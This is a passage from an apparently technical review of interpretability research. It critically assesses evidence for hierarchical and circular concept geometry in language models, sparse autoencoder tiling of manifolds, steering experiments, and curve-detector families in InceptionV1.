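| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The plant-to-animal vector had the expected effect on average, but its effects on individual words varied. A change of one standard deviation, 1.22, multiplies the odds of a particular reptile word against a particular mammal word by about 3.4. The calculation also isn't independent evidence, because the changes depend only on the concept vectors and the token vectors from which the researchers estimated them. The changes would therefore be the same for every text.

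### Nonsense categories and opposite emotions

The strongest criticism came from *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, which ran the same code on categories that should have failed. It replaced the animals with five lists of unrelated words, one of which began with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and the plots looked much the same as those for animals. Joy and sadness, which the critics expected to point in opposite directions, also appeared to be at right angles. A longer version, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, added that animal categories showed the same pattern when the token vectors were random and untrained.

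Part of the explanation is that unrelated directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular. Take two random vectors of length 1 in $n$ dimensions and rotate the space so that one of them lies along the first axis. The cosine between them is then the first coordinate of the other, $x_1$. The squares of all $n$ coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so

$$\mathbb{E}[x_1] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[x_1^2] = \frac{1}{n}.$$

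The typical size of the cosine is therefore $1/\sqrt{n}$. For Gemma 2B, which has 2,048 dimensions, this is 0.022, and about 95% of random pairs will have a cosine between −0.044 and 0.044. The vectors for two unrelated concepts should therefore have a small cosine.

The critics also gave an example with six tokens, $a$ to $f$. Suppose whitening makes their vectors perpendicular and gives them length 1. Call the first three tokens "bleggs" and the other three "rubes", and divide the bleggs into "lants" ($a$), "nants" ($b$) and "blips" ($c$). These categories mean nothing. Yet if the "blegg" vector is the average of $a$, $b$ and $c$, its dot product with $a$ is 1/3, and so is its dot product with itself. Therefore

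$$\ell_{\text{blegg}}\cdot(\ell_{\text{lant}} - \ell_{\text{blegg}}) = \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.$$

The critics used the sum of the three vectors, which does not satisfy this equation. Park and colleagues' rule for a vector's length requires the average, and with the average the made-up hierarchy satisfies the equation exactly.

It passes because the lants are a subset of the bleggs, which is a separate reason from near-orthogonality. If a parent vector is the average of its word vectors, and its children divide those words equally, the child vectors average to the parent vector. The differences between the children and the parent therefore sum to zero, so their dot products with the parent average zero, whatever the words are. With random word vectors, each dot product is also close to zero.

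Park replied that the plot of joy and sadness didn't test the claim, because the critics had plotted joy words on a plane defined by "sadness" and "all emotions" without estimating a vector for joy. When Park estimated both vectors from the critics' own word lists, their cosine was 0.22, ten times the typical value for random directions. The cosine between "sadness" and the difference between the two vectors was 0.68, far from a right angle. The positive cosine between joy and sadness fits the theory, since both are emotions and their vectors should share that component, as the vectors for mammals and birds share "animal".

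Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and described several that the group had added. They compare the cosine between the parent vector and the child vector minus the parent vector:

| Concepts | Words used for each estimate | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| True parent and child | All | Near 0 |
| Child with a random concept as its parent | All | Far from 0 |
| Shuffled token vectors | All | Near 0 |
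| True parent and child | Independent 70% samples | Near 0 |
| Shuffled token vectors | Independent 70% samples | About −0.2 |

The random parents are a weaker control than they seem. Park and colleagues introduced them to show that the right angles were not just a by-product of high dimensions. But if a child and an unrelated "parent" are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the parent and their difference is

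$$\frac{p\cdot(c-p)}{\|p\|\,\|c-p\|} = \frac{-1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx -0.71.$$

Near-orthogonality therefore predicts that random parents will fail the test. Their failure shows that the test rejects some pairs of concepts, but not that it would reject a made-up hierarchy, because there the child's words are still among the parent's.

Shuffling the token vectors tests that by creating categories such as {dog, sandwich, running} inside {dog, sandwich, running, France, scientist, diamond}. With complete word lists, these shuffled categories passed the original test as easily as the real hierarchy did. The likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1, and the critics were right about that test.

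Sampling 70% of each concept's words separately breaks this link, because some of the child's sampled words are missing from the parent's sample. If token vectors are random and concept vectors are averages, the expected cosine is about −0.24 when the parent has twice as many words as the child, and −0.19 when it has three times as many. Meaningless categories should therefore produce roughly the observed cosine of about −0.2.

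The real hierarchy still passed, most likely because animal words have something in common, so two different samples of them give similar "animal" vectors. The test therefore separates WordNet categories from random lists, but it might not separate them from other groups of words with similar vectors, such as words that tend to appear in recipes.

Sibling concepts such as mammals and birds provide a cleaner comparison because they have few or no words in common, so set inclusion can't make their vectors similar. In Gemma, the cosines between concepts followed their closeness in WordNet, as the theory predicts for siblings. After shuffling, sibling vectors were nearly perpendicular.

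Park and colleagues also describe categories such as {mammal, bird, fish} as polytopes, shapes whose corners are the concept vectors. This adds almost no evidence by itself. Any three points that aren't on a line form a triangle, and any four that aren't on a plane form a tetrahedron, so nonsense categories form polytopes too. The theory makes a stronger prediction, that the words in each category will gather at that category's corner when projected into the space of the polytope. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the words are somewhat dispersed in practice.

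### What word counts can produce

Passing the stricter test rules out random lists, but it doesn't show what produced the geometry. The network may have learned a special way of handling hierarchies, or the geometry may come from how often words appear near each other, as the circle of months does.

Word counts can produce parallelograms. Suppose royal words appear near "throne" eight times as often as expected by chance, which is a pointwise mutual information (PMI) of 3 bits, and female words appear near "dress" four times as often, which is 2 bits. If these effects add and there are no others, the PMI values with "throne" and "dress" are (0, 0) for "man", (0, 2) for "woman", (3, 0) for "king" and (3, 2) for "queen", which form an exact parallelogram. Word2vec embeddings approximately compress a table of PMI values, so they can preserve this shape.

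Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, made a similar argument for hierarchies. Using counts from Wikipedia, they found that words closer together in WordNet appear near each other more often. "Tree" and "plant" do so more than "tree" and "organism", for example. On average, their measure of co-occurrence, which is close to PMI when associations are weak, falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps $d$ between two words in the hierarchy:

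$$f(d) = 1.967\,e^{-1.235\,d}.$$

This gives 0.57 for words one step apart, 0.17 for two steps and 0.01 for four.

They then built embeddings from this formula alone, using the distances in WordNet and two fitted numbers but no language model. When they estimated concept vectors from separate 70% samples, as in the stricter version of the earlier test, the difference between a child's vector and its parent's was again nearly perpendicular to the parent's vector. Shuffling the parents gave cosines well away from zero. The pattern that Park and colleagues found in Gemma can therefore appear without any mechanism for handling hierarchies.

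The account also predicts something new, which is the order in which distinctions should appear. Take four words from two branches, with "flower" and "tree" under "plant" and "bird" and "fish" under "animal". Words in the same branch are two steps apart, and words in different branches are four steps apart. In embeddings built from the formula, the amount of variation along a contrast is its eigenvalue:

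| Contrast | Calculation | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Flower and tree against bird and fish | 1.967 + 0.166 − 2 × 0.014 | 2.11 |
| Flower against tree | 1.967 − 0.166 | 1.80 |
| Bird against fish | 1.967 − 0.166 | 1.80 |

The broad division between plants and animals has more variation than either of the finer divisions. Nava and Wyart proved that this coarse-to-fine ordering holds for the main divisions of any regular binary tree if co-occurrence depends only on distance and falls as distance grows.

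In tests on many 15-word trees from WordNet, the main directions of variation matched the theory's prediction much better than chance, both in word2vec embeddings and in the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B. One control shuffled the same 15 vectors among the positions in the tree. The real arrangement matched better, so the result didn't come merely from having 15 related words. The result also held without whitening, so it depends less on the choice of coordinates than the right angles do.

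Nava and Wyart conclude that hierarchical geometry is real but need not reflect a mechanism specific to hierarchies. That seems right, although showing that word counts can produce this geometry doesn't show that they are its only cause in Gemma. The concept vectors built from the formula varied more than Gemma's did, and something other than average co-occurrence could have made Gemma's more regular. But if the pattern would appear with or without a special mechanism, finding it gives little evidence about whether Gemma has one.

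As with the circle of months, the geometry is good evidence that Gemma learned which words belong to similar categories, but it isn't good evidence that Gemma uses "animal" to reason about birds, for instance by inferring that an unfamiliar bird must breathe. The geometry does affect the output, because the token vectors directly determine Gemma's predictions.

### From tokens to latents

Most of this evidence comes from single tokens in the model's final layer. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the method of Park and colleagues can't handle entities whose names take several tokens, such as the baseball player Babe Ruth. Their whitening procedure also works only for the final layer, and they leave open how to interpret angles in earlier ones. Researchers usually apply SAEs to those earlier layers, where the cosine between two decoder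 directions lacks the justification that whitening provides in the final layer. Nava and Wyart found the coarse-to-fine pattern in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama, but it was much weaker there.

Park and colleagues suggest that an interpretability method should represent a mammal as "animal" plus whatever makes it a mammal, because the full "animal", "mammal" and "bird" vectors overlap heavily. The sparsity penalty in an ordinary SAE instead favours a single latent pointing at "mammal", as it favoured dictionary B.

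The result can still pass the right-angle test. In dictionary B, the "starts with S" latent contributes (3, 0) on "sun", and the "short" latent contributes (3, 4) on "short". The difference, (0, 4), is at right angles to (3, 0), as the theory predicts for a parent and its child, even though the "starts with S" latent fails to fire on "short".

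## Circles and other curved shapes

A single direction can represent how much of something there is, but it suits the days of the week badly. If Monday to Sunday lay along a line, Sunday and Monday would be as far apart as any two days could be. On a circle, every day sits between the day before and the day after. A circle needs two coordinates, so with Monday as $d = 0$,

$$\text{day } d \mapsto \left(\cos\frac{2\pi d}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi d}{7}\right).$$

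Moving forward two days is then a turn of two-sevenths of the circle, whatever the starting day. Neither coordinate means much alone. The first is 0.62 on both Tuesday and Sunday, so it doesn't distinguish them.

Temperatures and ages tend to lie along a curve, while colours tend to lie on a curved surface because they vary in both hue and lightness. Researchers often call these shapes manifolds. An SAE might have one latent for each day of the week, and someone who studied these latents one at a time would find only seven separate word detectors. Only the relations among the latents could show that Sunday is next to Monday.

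### Circular days and months

Two unrelated features plotted together can also look like a shape. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines when a feature with several dimensions is more than a combination of simpler ones. It calls a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or parts that never occur together, as breeds of dog might. A circle can't be split either way, since knowing one coordinate leaves only two possible values for the other.

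To find irreducible features, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. They then reconstructed activations from one group at a time and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a ring. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a score for irreducibility. Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few other interpretable shapes.

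The order of the days around the ring is better evidence than the ring itself, because seven points scattered around a centre always form a ring in some order. There are 360 possible orders if the starting point and direction don't matter, and only one matches the calendar. For the twelve months, there are nearly 20 million. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for a match, even if someone looked at several planes before choosing one.

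Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles. On 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B, an open language model, got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. On 144 similar prompts about months, Mistral got 125 right and Llama got 143. GPT-2 got 8 of the day prompts and 10 of the month prompts right, about as many as guessing would give, even though it had both circles.

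In the two models that could do the task, the researchers changed the activation at the word for the starting day. They fitted a linear map from the activation's top five principal components to a circle, moved the activation to another day's place on that circle, and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

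With five adjustable numbers per coordinate, that map could nearly fit the seven days in any order, so a circle in scrambled order would be a useful control. A further experiment on Mistral is more convincing because it used the plane already identified from the grouped latents. Within a plane, a linear map can stretch or turn a ring but can't reorder the days. After this intervention, the new answer's score before conversion to a probability exceeded the old one's by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for the fitted map. When the researchers reused both maps two layers earlier, the new answer still led by 2.32 with the SAE's plane, but the two answers scored about the same with the fitted map.

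These are good reasons to think that the models read the starting day from the circle, but they don't show that the models add days by rotating it. A model that looked up "Monday plus two" in a table would react the same way if someone replaced Monday with Friday. Feucht and colleagues concluded in 2026 that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

### How a dictionary divides up a curve

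Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish two main ways an SAE can represent a curve. In capture, a small, fixed group of latents spans the space that contains the curve. All of them fire at every point, and how strongly each one fires gives the position on the curve. In tiling, different latents cover different stretches of the curve. One form of tiling is shattering, where the stretches hardly overlap, as with one latent per weekday. Another is dilution, where many latents overlap, several fire at each point, and no small group is enough to represent the curve.

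Sparsity pushes SAEs towards tiling for the same reason that it favoured dictionary B. One latent that points straight at an activation incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two that have to add up to it. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves that adding such latents lowers the usual penalty even when the original latents could already reconstruct everything. The proof assumes that the feature takes values in every direction within its space and that the SAE chooses the best activities for each input.

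A cap on the number of active latents can have the same result. If only one latent may fire, an SAE needs 32 evenly spaced latents to reconstruct every point on a circle around zero to within 10% of its radius, and 315 to get within 1%. Dalili and Mahdavi picked out 77 latents in Mistral 7B by their responses to the names of months. They propose an SAE that switches small groups of directions on and off together. One group held the whole ring of months, but the method reconstructed activations less well than an ordinary SAE in matched comparisons on GPT-2.

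Bhalla and colleagues first tested their account on artificial data. They placed 48 shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space and made each activation by adding points from four of them. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, of which between 3 and 25 could be active at once. For each shape, they selected the few latents whose directions fitted it best and measured how well those latents alone reconstructed it.

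The score peaked at about four active latents. With fewer, the SAE shared latents among unrelated shapes, and with more, it used redundant ones. The peak is surprisingly low, because four shapes together need about ten directions on average. An SAE with four active latents can't give every shape its full set of directions, so even the best-scoring SAE must fall short of the paper's definition of capture.

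Bhalla and colleagues then studied layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using five types of SAE and concepts such as days, colours, temperatures, ages and years. Reconstruction kept improving as they added latents well beyond the number of dimensions each shape needed, then levelled off. They classify this as dilution. For years, some latents followed the last digit and fired every ten years, while others responded to the decade. A label such as "years ending in 7" could be accurate for one of these latents without indicating that there is a timeline.

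Two dictionaries can also tile the same curve in different ways and reconstruct it equally well, which may be one reason latents vary between training runs.

### Finding the latents that belong together

If the meaning is spread over a group, researchers need a way to find the group. Bhalla and colleagues use the Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets. Let $s_i$ be +1 when latent $i$ is active and −1 when it isn't. The model gives each pattern of activity the probability

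$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

The field $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires in general. The coupling $J_{ij}$ describes the link between latents $i$ and $j$ once the model has accounted for all the others. A positive coupling means the two tend to fire together, a negative coupling means one tends to be off when the other is on, and a coupling of zero means they have no direct link.

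With only two latents, and the counts defined earlier for simple co-activation measures, the formula reduces to

$$J = \tfrac{1}{4}\ln\frac{n_{11}\,n_{00}}{n_{10}\,n_{01}}.$$

The latents A and B fire independently within mathematical passages and nowhere else. Across all 10,000 passages the counts are 800, 8,800, 200 and 200, so $J$ is 1.29. Adding a latent that fires in exactly the 1,250 mathematical passages reduces the coupling between A and B to zero, because within those passages the counts are 800, 50, 200 and 200 and the fraction is 1. If the dictionary has no latents that track mathematics, the coupling stays at 1.29, because the Ising model can correct for a topic only as far as the dictionary represents it.

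The signs also help to distinguish the ways of representing a shape:

| | Latents in the group | Active on one input | Couplings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | About as many as the shape has dimensions | All of them | Mostly positive |
| Shattering | Many more | One or a few | Mostly negative |
| Dilution | Many more | Overlapping subsets | Mixed |

Bhalla and colleagues look for clusters of latents with strong positive or negative couplings, then keep those whose activity varies mainly in a few dimensions. In the artificial data, the couplings separated the shapes most cleanly when the SAE had roughly 8 to 16 active latents. In an SAE for Llama, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group they hadn't looked for, which seems to track how imprecise measurements are in scientific text.

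Negative couplings can be misleading, because unrelated latents may also never fire together. Latents for "Tuesday" and "banana", for example, never fire on the same token. Two independent latents that each fire on one token in 10,000 would fire together about once in 100 million tokens, so finding no overlap in a smaller sample is hardly evidence of a shared shape. Random networks also yield many single-token latents, and these would exclude one another just as weekday latents do.

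Bhalla and colleagues compared the Ising couplings with simpler measures on nine latents, the three that best represented each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature). They calculated five measures for every pair of latents. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation, $P(B \mid A)$, grouped the latents by concept most clearly. The cosine between decoder directions and the Pearson correlation between activation strengths did not recover the groups.

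The researchers used the concept labels to choose the nine latents, which give only nine pairs that belong together. The result also gives little reason to prefer the Ising model to conditional co-activation, which is much easier to calculate.

It also doesn't show that cosines are useless, since Engels and colleagues used them to find their rings. Suppose that each weekday's direction combines a shared component of length 1 with a position on a circle of radius 1. Neighbouring days then have a cosine of 0.81, and days three apart have a cosine of 0.05. If we link every pair above 0.5, each day joins the next and the whole week ends up in one group. But if we have latents only for Monday, Wednesday and Saturday, no pair passes the threshold. Testing only three latents per concept could therefore make cosines look worse than they are.

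Bhalla and colleagues consider it possible but unreliable to recover shapes from a finished dictionary, because latents that respond to a mixture of things blur the co-activation patterns. They regard the method as a workaround until someone builds an SAE that treats shapes as its basic units. They also leave open whether activations lie on manifolds in the mathematical sense.

### Arcs and waves from smooth data

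A curve in a PCA plot can appear without any mechanism that produces curves. In *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss Shinn's demonstration from the same year, in which PCA produced oscillations from signals that were smooth or shifted in time but did not oscillate.

*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works through a simple case. Suppose every neuron's activity is the same bump $z(t)$, but neuron $i$ has its own strength $a_i$ and a small delay or advance $\tau_i$. Then

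$$a_i\, z(t + \tau_i) \approx a_i\, z(t) + a_i \tau_i\, z'(t).$$

The data now vary mainly in two ways, one shaped like the bump and one like its slope. The slope rises above zero and then falls below it, like a wave. Plotting one component against the other gives a curve. In *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, six simulated neurons with random time offsets were enough to produce a horseshoe.

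Even a random walk in many dimensions traces smooth waves under PCA. *The purposeful drunkard* warns that activations followed from layer to layer can behave like such a walk. A smooth path through the layers is therefore poor evidence that the network is doing anything orderly.

PCA also tends to bend concepts that run from low to high into an arc when neighbouring values, such as 60 and 61 degrees, have similar activations. The arc shows that similarity, which may be worth knowing, but the bend is not further evidence. A closed ring of weekdays is harder to explain this way. If only consecutive days from Monday to Sunday had similar activations, PCA would give an arc with a gap, so the similarity between Sunday and Monday needs another explanation.

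*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* showed that word co-occurrence counts can produce a circle for the months. Whenever the similarity between items depends only on their distance around a ring, the principal components are sines and cosines, which can place the items on a circle.

For example, suppose two weekdays have a similarity of 1 if they are the same, 0.5 if they are one day apart, 0.25 if two and 0.125 if three. Apart from the component that all seven days share, PCA gives three pairs of waves:

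| Wave | Variance of each component in the pair | Share of the total for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Once around per week | 1.29 | 61% |
| Twice around | 0.48 | 23% |
| Three times around | 0.36 | 17% |

The largest pair is a cosine and a sine that complete one cycle, and together they trace the circle in the formula at the start of this section. The faster waves appear as ripples when researchers plot more components. For a sequence that doesn't wrap around, such as years, the theory correctly predicts an open curve.

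The months still formed a circle when the researchers removed every count of one month appearing near another. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still put the months in order, leaving aside "May", which has other meanings. Seasonal words explain this, since a word like "ski" appears near "December" more than near "August". A handful of such words was enough to rebuild the order, but the words for the numbers from one to seventeen were not.

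A model trained on damaged text can still learn the circle because the text contains the calendar information many times. The circle's survival is therefore a sign of this repetition, though such survival would normally be evidence that a feature is real.

### Steering along the curve

An intervention can test whether positions on a curve affect the model's output, which neither PCA nor word counts can establish. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted a smooth curve through Llama 3.1 8B's average activations for each possible answer to questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. Moving activations along the curve from Monday to Thursday shifted probability to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Moving them in a straight line between the same endpoints made probability jump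 between days that weren't neighbours, and sometimes made unrelated words more likely than any day.

The researchers also measured how much the model's answer probabilities differed between each pair of days. These differences correlated at 0.99 with distances along the activation curve and at 0.89 with straight-line distances. For ages, the correlations were 0.999 and 0.36. Distances along the curve therefore match differences in the outputs better than straight-line distances do, which the curve's shape alone could not have shown.

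However, part of the orderly progress from day to day is guaranteed, because the curve passes through each day's average activation in calendar order. An activation moved along it will reach Tuesday's average before Wednesday's. Behavior between the averages is more informative. Wurgaft and colleagues also steered at layer 28 of 32, where activations are close to becoming output probabilities, so blending two days there may just blend two answers.

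In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) repeated the steering at layer 2. The output now changed in steps, changing little near each day and rapidly in between. They also measured how much a small push at any point in the plane altered layer 28. Sensitivity was lowest in seven spokes, one running outwards through each day. Earlier research had found low sensitivity around naturally occurring activations, so activations in the gaps between the spokes may be ones that do not normally occur in the model.

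Gupta and colleagues looked for anything that might fill the gaps between days. Time of day was the obvious candidate, because Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" moves Monday's activation towards Tuesday's. Gupta and colleagues found the same drift, but for clock times it was at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar drifts. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equal push along a time-of-day direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.

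Prompts that left the day uncertain didn't produce activations in the gaps either. When a prompt said that a flight left sometimes on Monday and sometimes on Tuesday, the activation moved inwards along one day's spoke instead of settling between the two. In 32,799 excerpts from web pages, activations for the same day were widely scattered. Most of the scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted that shift, seven separate clusters remained.

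The evidence from sensitivity is the weakest. Removing weekday names from the measured output considerably reduced the pattern but didn't eliminate it, and nobody knows how reliably low sensitivity marks out natural activations. Still, together with the tests of time, uncertainty and ordinary text, it makes a good case that the model has seven states in a circle and that the line between them comes from the curve-fitting. In this model, Monday is stably next to Tuesday, but the point halfway between them doesn't stably represent Monday night.

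There are only seven days of the week, so this may not carry over to concepts that vary continuously. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations along a temperature curve, and the model's choice of words shifted smoothly from "freezing" to "burning". Temperatures allow a stricter test than days do, because there are real values between any two points. A researcher could fit the curve without any temperatures from 60 to 70 degrees, then check whether the omitted temperatures fall on it and whether steering to 65 has the same effect as a prompt that mentions 65.

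## Curve detectors and misleading visualizations in image models

The orientation of a curve is cyclic, like the days of the week, but a researcher can also rotate a picture by any angle and measure how the network responds. This makes symmetry a practical test of whether features belong together. If two features detect the same shape in different orientations, rotating the picture should move the response from one feature to the other.

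The best-known case comes from InceptionV1, a 2014 Google network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. It is convolutional, so each unit (a neuron copied across the image) applies the same weights at every position. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten units in an early layer called mixed3b. Each seemed to respond to curves in one orientation, although nobody had trained the network to detect curves. These units are part of the network itself, so no SAE could have created the relations between them.

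### Responses that move as the picture turns

Cammarata and colleagues took photographs that made one curve unit fire, rotated them, and recorded how every unit in the curve family responded. Each unit's response peaked around its preferred orientation, and as one unit's response fell, the next unit's rose.

The technical name for this is equivariance. If $f(x)$ is the list of the ten responses to an image patch $x$, and $g$ is a rotation, then

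$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x),$$

where $g$ on the right-hand side moves each response along to the next unit. With ten evenly spaced units, a patch that produces (0, 3, 9, 3, 0, …) should produce (0, 0, 3, 9, 3, …) after a turn of 36 degrees. The real family matches this only roughly, because its orientations are unevenly spaced and leave two large gaps.

Units for straight lines would also take over from one another in this way, but each would respond twice in a full rotation, because a line looks the same after half a turn. The curve units in mixed3b respond once, though simpler curve units in the two layers before it still have a weak second response at 180 degrees.

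Rotating photographs doesn't show which part of them matters. Many of the images that most strongly activated one unit, number 379, were of clocks. Cammarata and colleagues therefore drew plain curves without clocks, and some of these raised the unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. Sharp angles had a weaker effect, which grew as the corners became rounder. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could also shift the activation by several standard deviations.

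One of the researchers then sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. Unit 379 was highly selective for curves when it fired strongly, but it seldom fired strongly. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its total activation. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to noise and to faint curves that the labelling missed. They found such curves in many of the images, but the 55% figure makes a second function more plausible than the drawings alone would suggest.

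### Weights that rotate too

The layer before mixed3b contains smaller curve detectors. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines the weights from these early units to the curve detectors in mixed3b. When an early unit and a later one have the same orientation, the weights between them form a 5 × 5 grid whose positive values trace a curve. The later unit therefore fires when the early one detects a matching piece of curve at each point along the arc. Early units with the opposite orientation inhibit it.

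For a later unit with a different orientation, the whole pattern of weights turns by the same angle. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, write this as

$$W_{a \to b} = W_{T(a) \to T(b)},$$

where $T$ replaces each unit with its rotated counterpart.

This helps to show how far the check on the weights is independent of the check on the responses. Leaving out positions and biases, a later unit computes $b(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sum_a W_{a \to b}\, a(x)\big)$. Suppose the early units already take over from one another perfectly, so that $T(a)$ responds to the rotated image $gx$ exactly as $a$ responds to $x$. Then

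$$T(b)(gx) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_a W_{T(a) \to T(b)}\, T(a)(gx)\Big) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_a W_{a \to b}\, a(x)\Big) = b(x).$$

If the early units and the weights are both symmetric, the later responses have to be symmetric too, so checking the responses after the weights adds little. Checking the weights after the responses can add more, because differently wired units can respond alike. The weights also don't depend on which images someone picks to study a unit, so an unlucky sample that made a unit look like a curve detector couldn't also arrange its weights in an arc.

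The published example is favourable because Olah and colleagues chose four curve detectors, at right angles to one another, for their clean weights and even spacing. The plotted weights also merge two steps of the computation and ignore a ReLU between them. *Zoom In* acknowledges many smaller weights whose role nobody understands.

### A hand-built copy

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set every weight in a small network by hand, based on what they had read from InceptionV1's weights. The network's units responded to drawn curves of various radii and orientations much as InceptionV1's did.

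A description of an algorithm can sound complete while leaving out a crucial step. The hand-built network shows that the steps Cammarata and colleagues described are enough to detect curves. It is weaker evidence about what else the original units do, because the comparison used only curves. If unit 379 also fired on some kind of fur, the comparison would not have revealed it.

The three checks therefore guard against different mistakes, but the researchers applied all of them to ten units they had picked for already looking like a family. *Zoom In* gives seven arguments for curve detectors, including these three, and none involves comparing the family with units from an untrained network. Random weights seem very unlikely to form a rotating arc, so I expect few artifacts to pass that check, but nobody has measured how many do.

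Rotation is a useful test in InceptionV1 only because nothing in the architecture forces the units to have rotated copies. Olah and colleagues trained a network in which half the units came in 16 rotated copies by design. Those units would pass the checks on responses and weights even before training, whatever they detected. Position is not a useful test in InceptionV1, because convolution guarantees that a unit that detects a curve on the left will also detect it on the right.

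Olah and colleagues predicted that, if they had understood InceptionV1's families, similar ones should form in the specially designed network, which has the symmetry built in. They found counterparts of InceptionV1's curve, boundary and fur detectors at the corresponding depth, although the network classified images very badly. The prediction could have failed, because the design fixed how the copies were related but not what they detected.

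Photographs contain curves in every orientation, so the symmetry of the units probably comes from the training images, much as the circle of months comes from text. This is less of a problem than it was for the months, because the curve weights are themselves a mechanism that training produced.

### What ten units can't show

Cammarata and colleagues spent months studying the curve detectors, though they had expected to spend a week. Studying one family this closely doesn't show how often the network's other units can be interpreted as successfully, and some of those respond to a much less coherent mix of things. For example, *Zoom In* describes a unit in a later layer that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues also saw curve detectors in several other image networks, including AlexNet and VGG19, but call this evidence anecdotal.

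Curves are also unusually easy to test because anyone can draw one and rotate it. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss et al., 2021) applied similar tests to units that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. In other InceptionV1 families, the units differ from one another in colour or size. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less common and mirror-image pairs become more common, such as units for dog heads facing left and right. We should expect this if the symmetry comes from the training photographs, which show many dogs facing each way and few upside down. But there is no obvious way to rotate a sentence, and we know of no set of transformed copies to compare with a "deception" latent in a language model.

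Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on the network's early layers and found further curve detectors that filled gaps in the curve family, including some in orientations that no single neuron covered. This supports the use of relational evidence, because the pattern among known features indicated where another should be. The exact number of detectors may mean little, though, because if curve orientation forms a continuous ring, as some evidence suggests, an SAE can tile it with as many latents as are available.

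### Searching for families automatically

Finding these families by eye takes a long time. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) automates the search with a variant of the SAE. Gorton makes 32 versions of each image, using 16 rotations with and without a mirror flip. The encoder takes the activation at one point of the original image, and the decoder is trained to predict the activations at the matching point in all 32 versions. Each latent's decoder vector therefore consists of 32 blocks, one per version.

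Rotating a latent means shifting its blocks. Gorton measures how closely two latents are related by trying every transformation $g$ and keeping the best match:

$$S_{ij} = \max_{g} \cos\big(f_i,\ g(f_j)\big).$$

On mixed3b, latents grouped by this measure formed clusters that largely matched the families researchers had already proposed. Comparing the blocks within one latent also showed its kind of symmetry. The blocks of a curve latent matched only after a full turn, while those of a line latent matched after half a turn.

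This is a good way to check a latent's name. A supposed curve latent whose blocks repeat after half a turn probably detects lines. But a match between blocks is weak evidence that the network learned anything. If one latent fires on a pattern and another fires on the same pattern turned by 90 degrees, the first latent's blocks hold the typical activations for the pattern at 0, 22.5, 45 degrees and so on, and the second latent's blocks hold the same activations starting from 90 degrees. The two sets match when one is shifted by four places, whichever network computed the activations. Likewise, a line turned by 180 degrees is the same picture, so any network would give it the same activation.

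An untrained InceptionV1 might therefore produce many of the same clusters, as long as the method found latents for patterns in its input. Gorton compared the results only with an ordinary SAE on the trained network, and the SAE's families were less distinct. But Gorton measured those families with plain cosine similarity, which counts two orientations of a curve as different, so some of the clearer separation must come from the new measure rather than the new dictionary.

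### Pictures that a unit never responds to in practice

The case for curve detectors used feature visualization as well as rotation and weights. This method starts from noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to make a chosen unit fire more strongly. For the curve units, the result was always a curve. *Zoom In* treats this as causal evidence, because everything in the final image was added to make the unit fire more strongly.

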